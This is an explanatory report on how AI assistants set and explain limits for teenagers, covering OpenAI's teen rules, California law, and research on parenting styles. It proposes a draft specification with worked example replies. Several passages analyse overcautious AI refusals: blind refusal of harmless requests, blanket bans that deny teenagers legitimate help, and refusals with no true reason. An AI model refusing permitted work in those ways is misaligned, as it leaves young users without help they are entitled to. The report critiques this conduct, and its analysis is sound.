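| Relying on the AI between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |

The friendlier, relationship-seeking versions were more engaging at first, but their lead fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Attachment grew over the same weeks. For every 23 people who had a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. After a month, the friendlier versions had not made people less lonely, anxious or depressed than the colder ones.

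People became most attached to a moderately friendly version of the chatbot and reacted against the most gushing one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical chatbots released in 2025 were already close to that moderate level of friendliness. A company therefore can't solve the problem just by avoiding extreme declarations of love.

### A plain tool or a trusted listener?

One position is that an assistant for minors should be courteous but plainly a tool. It shouldn't suggest affection or loyalty, because it can't act on them, for example by turning up at the hospital. The British trial supports this position, since friendliness increased attachment without improving well-being. The finding that young people with weaker family ties prefer the relational style also supports it. A warm tone may also make answers worse. NYU Stern cites Oxford research in which training language models to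 be warmer made them less reliable.

Claims of feeling can also reverse the roles, so that the minor looks after the assistant. A 14-year-old who wants help with homework shouldn't have to worry about hurting the assistant's feelings. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that AI companions lead people to look after them as well as to seek comfort from them. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a classifier had marked as probably written by teenagers. Some users felt guilt and obligation toward the AI, or grief over it, even though they knew it was artificial.

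The opposing view is that teenagers won't heed or confide in a cold assistant. Teenagers tell responsive parents more, and the young people in the American experiment trusted the relational chatbot more. A teenager who can't talk to anyone at home may have few other places to turn. If the assistant answers her impersonally, she may switch to a companion app with fewer limits or, if she is being hurt, tell no one.

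*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a computer simulation of students consulting a chatbot. A response style that pushed students back toward reality made them less dependent on the chatbot, but did so by rejecting them. Their stress rose, and the rejected students never used the chatbot again. Because no humans took part, the simulation shows how this problem could arise but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

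The evidence that people won't confide in a cold assistant is surprisingly weak. In the British trial, comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, and friendliness added only 2.5 points. People also came to like the colder versions slightly more over the month. But participants had agreed to keep talking to the version they were given, whereas a teenager at home can close the app. The trial also measured how comfortable people felt about disclosure, and feeling comfortable is easier than admitting to self-harm.

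*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes mixed findings on whether warmth makes people accept a chatbot. People may also follow a warm chatbot when it is wrong. It is still unclear whether warmth helps a chatbot set limits, because neither the American experiment nor the British trial tested whether people accept a refusal more readily from a friendlier chatbot.

### Attention without affection

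The two positions are easier to reconcile if "warmth" means more than one thing. An assistant can pay attention to what a teenager says, take her reasons seriously and speak to her respectfully without claiming to love her. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) makes a related distinction between understanding what someone feels (cognitive empathy) and sharing the feeling (affective empathy).

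Suppose a classmate has shared a 14-year-old's private messages, and she asks an assistant to make a fake screenshot in revenge.

| Manner | Reply |
|---|---|
| Flat | "I can't help with that." |
| Attentive | "Having your messages passed around sounds humiliating. I won't make a fake screenshot, because people would believe it and she couldn't easily undo the damage. I can help you report what she did, or work out what to say to her." |
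| Affectionate | "I hate that she did this to you. I care about you so much, and it would break my heart to see you stoop to her level." |

The attentive reply shows that the assistant understood what happened, gives a true reason, and offers a next step. The affectionate reply gives no useful reason. It also uses psychological control by trying to make the minor feel guilty about the assistant's supposed feelings.

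Existing experiments only partly support separating attention from affection. In the American study, the relational chatbot claimed to care and also invited the student to say more. The transparent one asked no questions and kept referring to students in general. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that perceived warmth may have contributed to their results. The British trial varied jokes, simulated emotion and personal interest together. Neither study included a chatbot that was highly attentive but claimed no feelings.

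The painting experiment makes it plausible that supportive limits don't depend on parental love. The adult kept the children interested by offering sympathy and a reason for the limits, and she didn't have to say that she loved them. An assistant can also offer sympathy and a reason when it sets a limit.

But attention may create some dependence by itself. People in the British trial who discussed personal matters relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed policy, a much larger gap than between the friendly and cold versions. A teenager who gets patient, intelligent attention every evening could become attached even if the assistant never says it cares. The Reddit posts suggest that telling her it has no feelings may not prevent this. Dropping claims of affection is still sensible, because they are a likely cause of attachment and nobody has shown that setting a clear limit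 requires them.

### Could an assistant displace parents?

An assistant that sets limits as a parent does might take over part of the parent's job, by making decisions that belong to the family or by becoming the one a child talks to.

A mother who lets her son stay up until eleven has good reason to object if his assistant tells him to be in bed by ten. The assistant can best avoid overriding parents by mainly limiting what it does itself. For example, it can decline to play a boy's girlfriend in any household without deciding whether he may have a real one. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 53 studies in *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* and found that parents and professionals remained responsible for interpreting the AI's output and deciding how to use it. But they found little evidence on how families negotiate authority and rules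 around AI.

A child may also confide less in her parents, which is harder to prevent. Parents learn most of what they know about their children's lives from the children themselves, so they may know less if a child tells everything to an assistant. Adeloju (2026), in *Designing AI responsibly for youth starts with systems design*, warns that a chatbot could gradually replace the relationships children need to develop, and reports that school guidance on AI seldom mentions this risk.

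In the British trial, a month with a friendlier chatbot had no measurable effect on loneliness or social connection, which is mildly reassuring. But the participants were adults who talked to it for a few minutes a day. A 13-year-old who spends two hours a night with a companion chatbot could be affected differently, especially if she already has few friends.

Many teenagers who confide in an assistant would otherwise tell nobody. People interviewed by Yu and colleagues suggested that assistants use these moments to guide teenagers back to other people. If a boy mentions bullying, the assistant can ask whether he has told an adult he trusts and help him plan how to start that conversation. Zhao similarly recommends making help easy to find while leaving young people some choice over it. The boy might choose an aunt or a coach, and if his father is the one hurting him, the assistant shouldn't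 send him to his father.

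## How do current assistants set limits for minors?

OpenAI instructs ChatGPT to refer troubled teenagers to people they trust. It also publishes more about its rules for under-18s than many technology companies. The rules provide considerable structure and some autonomy support. But several of the strictest are plain prohibitions, and OpenAI rarely explains in its announcements what ChatGPT should tell a teenager who asks for something prohibited.

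### Four commitments

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company first published it in May 2024 and added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments:

- put teenagers' safety first when it conflicts with other goals;
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help;
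- treat teenagers as teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults;
- be transparent, by making expectations clear.

Psychologists use "structure" to mean making expectations clear and keeping to them. Not talking down to a teenager is part of autonomy support. Putting safety first matters because it overrides other priorities, but it doesn't belong to any parenting style, since strict and lenient parents would both say they do it.

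In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, while giving adults as much freedom as possible. ChatGPT would flirt with an adult who asked it to, or help an adult novelist with a story about a suicide, but it would do neither for a teenager.

OpenAI names six areas in which ChatGPT should take extra care with teenagers: suicide and self-harm, romantic or sexual roleplay, explicit or graphic material, dangerous substances and activities, eating problems and worries about appearance, and requests for help hiding unsafe behavior. In these areas it promises stronger safeguards, safer alternatives and encouragement to find help offline. If the danger is immediate, ChatGPT should urge the teenager to contact emergency or crisis services. Offering alternatives is sensible, since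 adults in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues reacted better to a refusal that included one.

Knutsson (2025) reports in *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain* that ChatGPT must avoid immersive romantic roleplay with teenagers, and even non-graphic sexual or violent roleplay. It also shouldn't help them hide risky behavior from their caregivers. These limits hold even if the teenager calls the request fictional, historical or educational.

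That last condition closes an obvious loophole, because anyone can say that a question is for a story. But it could also deny help to teenagers who have good reason to ask. A 16-year-old whose friend has died by suicide may want to write about it for her English class. An assistant following Altman's version of the rule would refuse to help her, though it would help an adult with the same request.

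The rule on secrets has a similar weakness. It makes sense for a boy who wants to hide his drinking from his mother, but a girl who is afraid of her father may have good reasons to keep things from him. Whether the rule protects her depends on what ChatGPT treats as unsafe.

### Limits on affection

In August 2026 OpenAI extended its limits for under-18s beyond a ban on romantic roleplay. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it is conscious or has feelings.

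OpenAI's limit would rule out much of what the relational chatbot said in Kim and colleagues' experiment, even though most of the young people preferred that chatbot. The limit is still reasonable because friendlier chatbots increased attachment in the British trial.

OpenAI changed the Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new version, which is organized around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news article, compares it with the August version. The principles for under-18s previously had their own chapter and are now a section of the chapter on minimizing harm. Everything in that chapter applies to teenagers, along with extra requirements such as involving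 a trusted adult when safety is at stake.

OpenAI also deleted most of its instructions about style, including one to be warm, and now leaves many details of style and personality to the user's preferences. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to these changes, arguing that deleted instructions such as "love humanity" were about more than style.

Together, the two changes leave the written rules for teenagers with much more detail about demands than about warmth. The rules specify the affection ChatGPT must not show, but no longer include the general instruction to be warm. This doesn't necessarily make ChatGPT cold, because OpenAI still asks it to act with care and not to condescend.

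### More choice, but not about the teen rules

Some of October's additions come close to autonomy support. OpenAI tells its models not to lecture people who only asked for help. If someone wants to learn a skill and then asks the model to do the work, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let the person decide.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait. Placing the order without comment would break OpenAI's rule, and so would flatly refusing. A thoughtful parent might respond the same way to a 15-year-old who had made their own resolution about sweets.

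But the user in that example set the limit and can lift it. OpenAI ranks its rules by who can change them, and neither users nor outside developers can change the rules it bases on a user's age. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) confirms that teenagers can't switch off the protections in their version of ChatGPT.

This firmness is an advantage according to Patterson's account of coercion, because pushing never works. But OpenAI's ranking also gives a 17-year-old no way to change a rule by offering a good reason.

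She is also subject to much the same rules as a 13-year-old. In the statement OpenAI published with its December principles, the American Psychological Association encouraged developers to be more protective of younger users. But OpenAI's announcements describe one experience for everyone from 13 to 17, which ends at 18, while most families loosen their rules more gradually.

### ChatGPT for Teens

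OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It automatically places people in this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its age-prediction system estimates that they are under 18. The system bases its estimate on how a person uses ChatGPT. When the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the teen version and lets adults prove their age.

This cautious approach restricts many adults. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers who haven't given their real age, and the rest are adults. A system that catches 90% of the teenagers and wrongly flags 10% of the adults would put 90 teenagers and 90 adults into the teen version. If OpenAI made the system more cautious, so that it caught 97% of the teenagers but flagged 25% of the adults, it would put 97 teenagers and 225 adults there.

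Age prediction can also make limits less predictable for teenagers. OpenAI has since changed the system to use signals that emerge as people use ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*. A 16-year-old might work on a violent adventure story with ChatGPT on Monday and find on Tuesday that it won't continue because the system now predicts she is under 18. Unless ChatGPT gives her that reason, the refusal will seem arbitrary.

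Schoolwork is probably where teenagers meet limits most often. O'Leary reports that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. The teen version handles this in three ways:

- Study Mode asks guiding questions and works through a problem step by step.
- Homework reminders appear when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, and direct them to Study Mode.
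- Study Hours are times, chosen by the teenager or a parent, when Study Mode is on by default.

Study Hours are the most authoritative of these because everyone knows the rule in advance and a teenager can choose it herself, much as preschoolers using the video app could decide beforehand how long to watch. The homework reminder is harder to classify. If a student can read it and still ask for the answer, it leaves her a choice, much as the October rules do for users in general. If she can't, it is a limit that depends on the software correctly distinguishing cheating from checking her work.

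Break reminders encourage teenagers to step away after a long session, but teenagers can ignore them. Quiet Hours let parents with linked accounts block ChatGPT at set times. This is close to an ordinary curfew and has the same drawback, since the software only enforces the limit and parents still have to explain it.

Parents with linked accounts also get notifications in a few high-risk situations, which OpenAI expanded in August to include eating disorders. OpenAI limits what the notifications reveal, and Elgan (2026) notes in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that parents still can't read the conversations. This limited access is closer to what the developmental experts interviewed by Yu and colleagues wanted than to what many of the parents wanted. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that some of the advertised protections worked in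 testing and others failed.

OpenAI also doesn't currently show ads to teenagers, even on the free plan, according to *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, its comparison of adult and teen settings. It therefore earns no advertising revenue from keeping them online longer, though it could still gain if they form a habit and pay for ChatGPT as adults. In Sora, OpenAI's video app, endless scrolling is off by default for teenagers.

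The newest restrictions concern violence. OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026 that it would filter more practical detail about weapons and security systems from its answers to teenagers, even when nothing suggests that the user means harm. A teenager who asks how a medieval crossbow worked may get a vaguer answer than an adult would. Teenagers can still ask how to prevent or defuse violence. OpenAI may also temporarily pause the account of any user, teenage or adult, who seems fixated on violence after ChatGPT has ended several conversations for that reason. It is working on telling parents when it pauses a teenager's account.

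### Rules for other developers

Many teenagers use AI through products built by companies other than the AI's developer. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers those companies ready-made policies for six areas: graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous activities and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods.

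Each policy consists of written instructions for gpt-oss-safeguard, a free OpenAI model that checks whether text breaks a given rule. Developers can use the model to block messages as they appear or to review conversations later. Clear definitions should make the blocking more consistent, since OpenAI notes that vague ones lead to gaps in some places and needlessly broad filters in others.

The six areas leave out two from OpenAI's own list for ChatGPT, self-harm and secrets about unsafe behavior. OpenAI describes the policies as a starting point and not its full set of internal rules. The policies also cover only content, so a developer who uses the filter can tell that a request for a crash diet breaks a rule but still has to decide what to say to the minor who asked. OpenAI recommends adding "thoughtful, age-appropriate responses" but leaves those to the developer. One of its advisers,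 the organization everyone.ai, has written a separate policy on behavior, which covers risks such as relying too much on a chatbot.

### Keeping minors out

Other companies have avoided some of these problems by excluding minors. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. In late 2025 Particle News reported that Anthropic was developing ways to spot likely minors from what they write, and that it disables accounts once it confirms they belong to minors. But since 2024 Anthropic has let other companies build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards.

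In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters and gave them tools for making stories instead.

Meta first removed passages from its internal standards that had permitted romantic interactions with children, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. It also said it would train its models not to flirt with minors or describe self-harm to them, and would keep minors away from custom chatbots made for sexual roleplay. In January 2026 it went further and announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version, though they could still use its general assistant.

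Google has instead expanded minors' access. It opened its chatbot to teenagers in November 2023, and in 2025 it began offering Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link.

A rule that excludes minors is easy to state and to apply consistently. But it gives a 15-year-old a reason to lie about her age, and if she succeeds, the assistant treats her as an adult. She also has a reason to hide anything that might reveal her age, such as trouble at school, which may be what she needs help with.

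### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Their operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

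- tell the user that they are talking to an AI;
- by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

A second California bill, SB 1119, goes further. O'Leary, writing on August 31, 2026 to urge Newsom to sign it, lists requirements to determine users' ages, assess risks before release, undergo independent audits, give parents controls, and limit targeted advertising. OpenAI's *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots* makes similar proposals in Europe, asking policymakers to require AI companies to adopt safety policies for under-18s.

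SB 243 requires some structure, since a reminder every three hours is predictable, but it doesn't require a chatbot to tell a minor why it refused a request.

### Which rules come with a reason?

The table sorts OpenAI's main rules and features by the kind of parenting behavior they most resemble.

| Rule or feature | Closest category | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage trusted offline help | Warmth | Offers support, though from other people |
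| Don't talk down to teenagers | Autonomy support | Takes their view seriously |
| Make expectations clear | Structure | States limits in advance |
| Study Hours | Structure, with autonomy support if the teenager sets them | Fixed times, known beforehand |
| Homework reminders | Structure | Redirect to a stated way of working |
| Break reminders | Structure | Prompt a break without forcing one |
| Quiet Hours | Structure if a parent explains them | The software only blocks access |
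| No romantic language or implied feelings | Plain prohibition | Rules out a kind of reply |
| No suicide or self-harm in fiction | Plain prohibition | Applies whatever the purpose |
| Less detail about weapons | Plain prohibition | Applies even to harmless questions |

Notifications to parents are a form of monitoring and don't fit any of these categories. Monitoring had the least causal support of the parenting practices discussed earlier.

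OpenAI says science supports its approach but seldom cites specific research. In December 2025 it called the under-18 principles "grounded in developmental science" and named the American Psychological Association as a reviewer, but cited no study. In March 2026 it credited existing research on how teenagers differ from adults without naming any, and in August it repeated that developmental science had informed its rules. For Study Mode, however, OpenAI links to research on learning techniques, which found that recalling and explaining material helps students more than passively reviewing it. The December, March and August announcements don't mention research on parenting styles, so any resemblance to authoritative parenting may be accidental or may have come from the advisers.

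The bans on weapons details and on suicide in fiction, as well as account pauses, would resemble authoritarian parenting if teenagers got no reason for them. OpenAI has explained these rules to the public, and according to Knutsson it has published sample refusals for romantic roleplay and extreme changes in appearance. But in its announcements, OpenAI doesn't commit to having ChatGPT give a teenager the reason each time.

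OpenAI says its users should be able to find out the important rules behind its models' behavior and the reasons for them. It relies mainly on the Model Spec to provide this information. A 14-year-old is unlikely to read that document after an assistant refuses to answer a question about crossbows.

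## How could an assistant's limits for minors be specified?

OpenAI has published much of what ChatGPT should decline to do for teenagers, but much less about how it should explain a refusal. The draft specification below covers both. It is an original proposal based on the research described so far. No company uses it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

Chatbots follow written instructions unevenly. *SAFE-Teen* tested 18 chatbots with and without a short prompt based on OpenAI's principles for under-18s. The prompt cut the overall failure rate from 43% to 25%. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. The prompt was better at reducing behavior it explicitly discouraged than at helping chatbots notice indirect risks, so developers should name each behavior they want to prevent.

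### The draft

These instructions are for an assistant talking with someone aged 13 to 17. An instruction labeled "Judgment" rests on reasoning or interviews, not on evidence that it works.

| Instruction | Main support |
|---|---|
| If anyone may be in immediate danger, follow the emergency steps first. | Judgment, with some support from simulated chats |
| Decide whether the request concerns safety, harm to others, a convention or the user's own taste. Leave taste to the user. | Correlations in families |
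| Consider how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could undo it. | Judgment |
| Look for a legitimate aim. Ask about it only if the answer would change your reply. | Judgment |
| Choose the least restrictive limit that would prevent the harm. | Judgment |
| State the limit plainly, and mention anything you have left out. | Judgment |
| Give one true reason, in one sentence. | Experiments with children, teenagers and adults |
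| Acknowledge what the user is trying to do. | Experiment with children |
| Offer something you can do. | Experiment with adults |
| Leave the user real choices. | Experiment with teenagers |
| Never shame or threaten the user. | Experiments and correlations |
| Never lecture, and never invent a reason. | Judgment |
| Never claim to love the user or to be hurt by them. | Experiment with adults |
| Don't give way merely because the user asks again. | Correlations in families |
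| Change the answer if new information changes the risk or the aim. | Judgment |

The experimental support for these instructions is narrow. The painting experiment and the British experiment on phone restrictions each tested two of them together, and neither involved an assistant.

### Is a limit needed?

Teenagers accept limits on safety and on harm to others more readily than limits on their own taste, as domain theory predicts. If a 14-year-old wants green hair, the assistant should help her dye it without damaging it.

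Conventions, such as school rules, deserve some weight but not automatic obedience. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the wording of refusals, cites research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around a rule even when the rule is unjust or absurd. An assistant should at least help a student argue against a school dress code she thinks is unfair.

An assistant should classify the whole situation, not just the topic of the request. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, showed chatbot replies to 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and the chatbot helped with the gift. Choosing a gift is usually a matter of taste, but this relationship makes the request a matter of safety.

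A request may also have an innocent aim that the assistant can't see. For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 about 12 invented exchanges. In one, the chatbot refused to tell a child how to open a door without a key, though the child may just have been locked out. Fourteen of the parents wanted the chatbot, in at least one exchange, to find out what the child meant.

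Asking every time would be tedious and intrusive, so the assistant should ask only when the answer matters. If it knows little and the possible harm is serious, it should start cautiously. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) reports broad agreement on this among the people consulted.

The assistant should then use the mildest response that would prevent the harm. From mildest to strictest, it can:

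- answer in full;
- answer and add a safety fact;
- answer but leave out a dangerous detail;
- help with part of the task;
- decline and offer something else.

For many worrying questions, one of the first two is enough. Cha and colleagues point out that in one child-safety benchmark, asking what happens if someone drinks too much at a party counts as inappropriate for a classroom. But a teenager who asks this may have a friend who has passed out, and would then need to know the signs of alcohol poisoning and when to call an ambulance.

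### How to word the limit

An assistant should put the limit and the most important advice first in its reply. Practitioners told Cha and colleagues that many chatbot replies were too long and that a young reader might stop reading after the first paragraph. The words should also suit the reader. One parent objected to "asphyxiation" in a reply about leaving the stove on.

The draft keeps the partial answer but states the limit plainly, with a sentence such as "I've left out the amounts, because they could hurt you." This wording may be slightly less popular than the vague partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested. Developers may also have to train models specifically to reply this way, because Zheng and colleagues found that models rarely gave partial answers and that the reward models used to score replies during training often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal.

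Plain refusals may harm a company less than it fears. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people disliked individual refusals, but they rated an AI that refused up to four of 18 questions about the same overall as one that never refused. Giving reasons also left people with a less negative view of AI refusals, whether the refusals were rare or frequent. However, none of these refusals was about safety.

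The reason an assistant gives for a limit has to be the real one, even when it is unflattering to the company. If the assistant is cautious because it can't tell how old the user is, it should say so instead of suggesting that the question was dangerous. One sentence is usually enough, and a longer explanation can easily become a lecture. Small phrases matter too. One parent told Driscoll and colleagues that the words "but I have to be clear" made them angry at the chatbot, even as an adult.

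An offer of help shouldn't help the user get around the limit. When a child asked how to reach a site that the school had blocked, some parents objected to a suggestion to try it at home. Any choices offered should also be ones the user can make. A boy who is afraid of both parents has no real choice if he is told, "You can tell your mother or your father."

An assistant can give a teenager an honest warning or threaten her in almost the same words. If the company may alert a parent about a risk of suicide, she should know this before the conversation becomes serious. The assistant is threatening her if it mentions the alert only to make her stop asking.

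Developers could apply these rules after a model has written a reply. *CR4T* (2026) proposes a system that critiques and rewrites replies for teenagers instead of just blocking them.

### Repeated requests and new information

General instructions don't reliably keep an assistant's limits in place when a teenager pushes back. In *SAFE-Teen*, pushback from the simulated teenager raised the failure rate on mental-health diagnosis by 11.8 percentage points without the teen prompt and by 9.9 points with it. The prompt made more difference on help with substance misuse, where it reduced the increase from 11.9 points to 4.0.

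When a user repeats a request, the assistant should restate the limit in fewer words and keep its offer of help open. It shouldn't become colder or give increasingly frightening reasons.

New information is different, but the assistant usually can't check it. Suppose p is the chance that a user's claim is true, B is the benefit of answering if it is true, and H is the harm of answering if it is false. Answering does more good than harm on average if

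pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (B + H)

Suppose a minor claims that an adult has approved a request. If helping would do as much good when the claim is true as harm when it is false, the claim only has to be more likely true than false. If the harm would be 19 times the benefit, the claim has to be more than 95% likely to be true. An assistant can't measure the benefit and harm precisely, but a rough comparison explains why "my teacher said it's fine" may justify writing a sample essay while "my doctor said it's fine" shouldn't justify writing a starvation diet. If a doctor really has prescribed a strict diet, the clinic can supply the plan, so the assistant's version adds little benefit.

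False claims of this kind are a realistic worry. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) gave three small, older language models 11,712 invented prompts about food. In some prompts the user disclosed an eating disorder, and in others the user claimed that a specialist had approved the request or said they were asking for a friend. A clinician reviewed 268 of the replies and judged up to about 30% of the replies to neutral requests unsafe, rising to 68% in risky contexts.

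New information can also make a limit stricter. A girl who asks about skipping lunch and then mentions that she fainted yesterday needs medical help more than advice about lunch.

### An extreme diet

Suppose a 15-year-old girl asks an assistant for a plan to lose ten kilos in a month, before a beach holiday. This is a matter of safety, because losing weight that fast could harm her, and some of the harm could be lasting. Her legitimate aim is to feel comfortable at the beach. The least restrictive limit that would protect her is for the assistant to withhold the plan and any calorie target but still help her with food.

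Even less extreme requests can produce unsafe plans. *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal, 2026) compared weight-loss plans from five chatbots with a dietitian's plans for four invented 15-year-olds who were overweight or obese. The chatbots' plans averaged 695 kilocalories a day less than the dietitian's, which had already cut about 500 a day for the two obese teenagers. Newer models may do better, but this gap is a good reason to leave individual weight-loss plans for minors to professionals.

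Reading down each column gives a complete reply.

| Part | Permissive | Authoritarian | Authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | "Sure, you know your body best!" | "No. I don't discuss diets with minors." | "I won't write a plan to lose ten kilos in a month." |
| Reason | "If it feels right, go for it." | "Those are the rules." | "You're still growing, and eating that little can damage your bones and heart." |
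| Aim | "You're going to look amazing." | "You shouldn't be so vain." | "It makes sense to want to feel comfortable at the beach." |
| Offer | "Here's your plan, with a calorie limit for each day." | "Talk to your parents." | "I can help you plan regular meals you like, or work out what to ask a doctor or dietitian." |
| Ending | "Want me to make it stricter?" | "If you ask again, I'll end this chat." | "Which would help more? If food has been worrying you a lot, we could start with that instead." |

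The permissive reply sets no limit. The authoritarian reply rules out the whole subject, including questions about breakfast, while the authoritative reply rules out only the dangerous plan.

"If it feels right" flatters her and gives her no information. "Those are the rules" may be true, but it leaves out why the rules exist. The authoritative answer gives her a reason she can use later, when the assistant isn't there.

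"You're going to look amazing" implies that she needs to be thinner, and calling her "vain" shames her for asking. The authoritative reply accepts her wish to feel comfortable without agreeing that losing weight is the way to achieve it. This is consistent with a study described in *Overweight and Obese Adolescent Girls*, in which girls were less likely to diet or binge if their parents talked about healthy eating instead of weight. The result is only a correlation, and parents may talk more about weight when a daughter is already dieting.

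The permissive offer gives her the means to hurt herself. "Talk to your parents" could be good advice, but the assistant doesn't know whether her parents are the ones telling her to lose weight. The authoritative reply offers her help now and suggests seeing a professional later.

The permissive reply invites her to go further, and the authoritarian one threatens her for asking again. The authoritative reply gives her a choice and makes it easy for her to bring up an eating problem without naming it.

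*Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of AI replies about eating disorders, uses a grading scale that would put the permissive plan in its worst category. The scale also rates a neutral, textbook answer about calories as moderately harmful if it doesn't take into account who might be asking. The safest replies avoid usable details and direct the person toward support. A reply could do both and still be rather cold, so the draft also requires the assistant to respond to what she wanted.

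### A finished essay

A 15-year-old boy wants a finished essay on *Macbeth*, due tomorrow morning. The main issue is a convention, his school's rules about doing his own work, along with some unfairness to his classmates. The harm is mild and he can mostly make up for it later. His aim is to hand something in on time, so the assistant can help him write instead of writing for him:

"I won't write an essay for you to hand in as your own, because your teacher needs to see what you can do. Being stuck the night before is stressful, though. If you tell me which scene you remember best, we can build an argument from it, or I can help you ask for an extension."

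There is a reasonable case for having no limit here. The consequences fall mostly on the 15-year-old, and he can get the essay from another chatbot in a minute. OpenAI's October rules for users in general have the assistant explain the trade-off and let the person decide. However, a 15-year-old may care too much about tonight and too little about the exam in June. OpenAI reports "promising gains" in student performance from its early evaluation of tools like Study Mode, but its announcement gives no figures. The limit therefore rests on judgment and should be easy to change.

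If a student says his teacher allows AI drafts, the assistant should write one, because little harm follows if he is lying. It should also write a sample essay on a different question if he wants to see how one works. If his essay is due in an hour, that doesn't justify writing it for him, but the assistant might adapt its help to the deadline by suggesting a three-paragraph outline and a short, honest email to the teacher.

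### A romantic role-play

A 15-year-old boy asks the assistant to be his girlfriend. He may want company, practice or fun. He may also see this as a personal matter, but the limit restricts only the role the assistant will play. The main risks are sexual content and attachment to software, and nobody knows how easily a teenager gets over such an attachment.

"I don't play a girlfriend for anyone under 18, because it's easy to get attached to software that can't really be part of your life. There's nothing wrong with wanting someone to talk to. I can help you write a love story about two characters, without sexual scenes, or work out what to say to someone you like."

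The people consulted for *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* treated a ban on romantic role-play with under-18s as non-negotiable, arguing that the risks are high and the benefits are small or available elsewhere. But Namvarpour and colleagues quote posts from users who argue that many teenagers use companion apps for comfort and creativity, and that restrictions aimed at sexual content take these away too. Under the draft, the assistant therefore declines to play a romantic partner but allows love stories and ordinary conversation. If a story between two characters moves toward sex, the assistant can pause it. Parents and experts interviewed by Yu and colleagues suggested using such moments to discuss comfort and healthy boundaries.

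If a minor says that he is only testing the assistant or that it's just a game, the assistant's answer stays the same, because neither claim reduces the risk much. The assistant should change its behavior as soon as a user says they are underage. One user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues described a chatbot that kept using sexual language after learning that the user was underage.

The refusal should also be gentle. A practitioner warned Cha and colleagues that a refusal like "I'm not your friend, go away" could make a young person more anxious.

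### Information on contraception

A 15-year-old girl asks how she can avoid getting pregnant and whether her parents would find out. This concerns her health and her private life. Withholding the information is more dangerous than giving it, since a pregnancy or an untreated infection could change her life. Her aim is legitimate, and she shouldn't have to explain it. The least restrictive limit is therefore no limit:

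"Condoms, the pill, the implant and the coil all help prevent pregnancy, and condoms also lower the risk of infections. If you've had unprotected sex in the past few days, it's important to contact a pharmacist or clinic today, because emergency contraception works best when you take it early. Privacy rules depend on where you live, and you can ask a clinic about them before giving your name. If anyone is pressuring you to have sex, I can help you find someone safe to talk to."

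The last sentence matters because the question could come from a girl with a 33-year-old boyfriend. But it should sound like an offer rather than an accusation. A practitioner told Cha and colleagues that a girl who doesn't see her relationship as abusive probably wouldn't call a number labeled "national sexual assault".

Many parents would object to this reply. Some believe sex before marriage is wrong, and others would want to have this conversation themselves. The assistant can respect them by not telling her whether to have sex and by offering to help her raise the subject at home. But it should still tell her how to prevent a pregnancy, even if that conflicts with their values.

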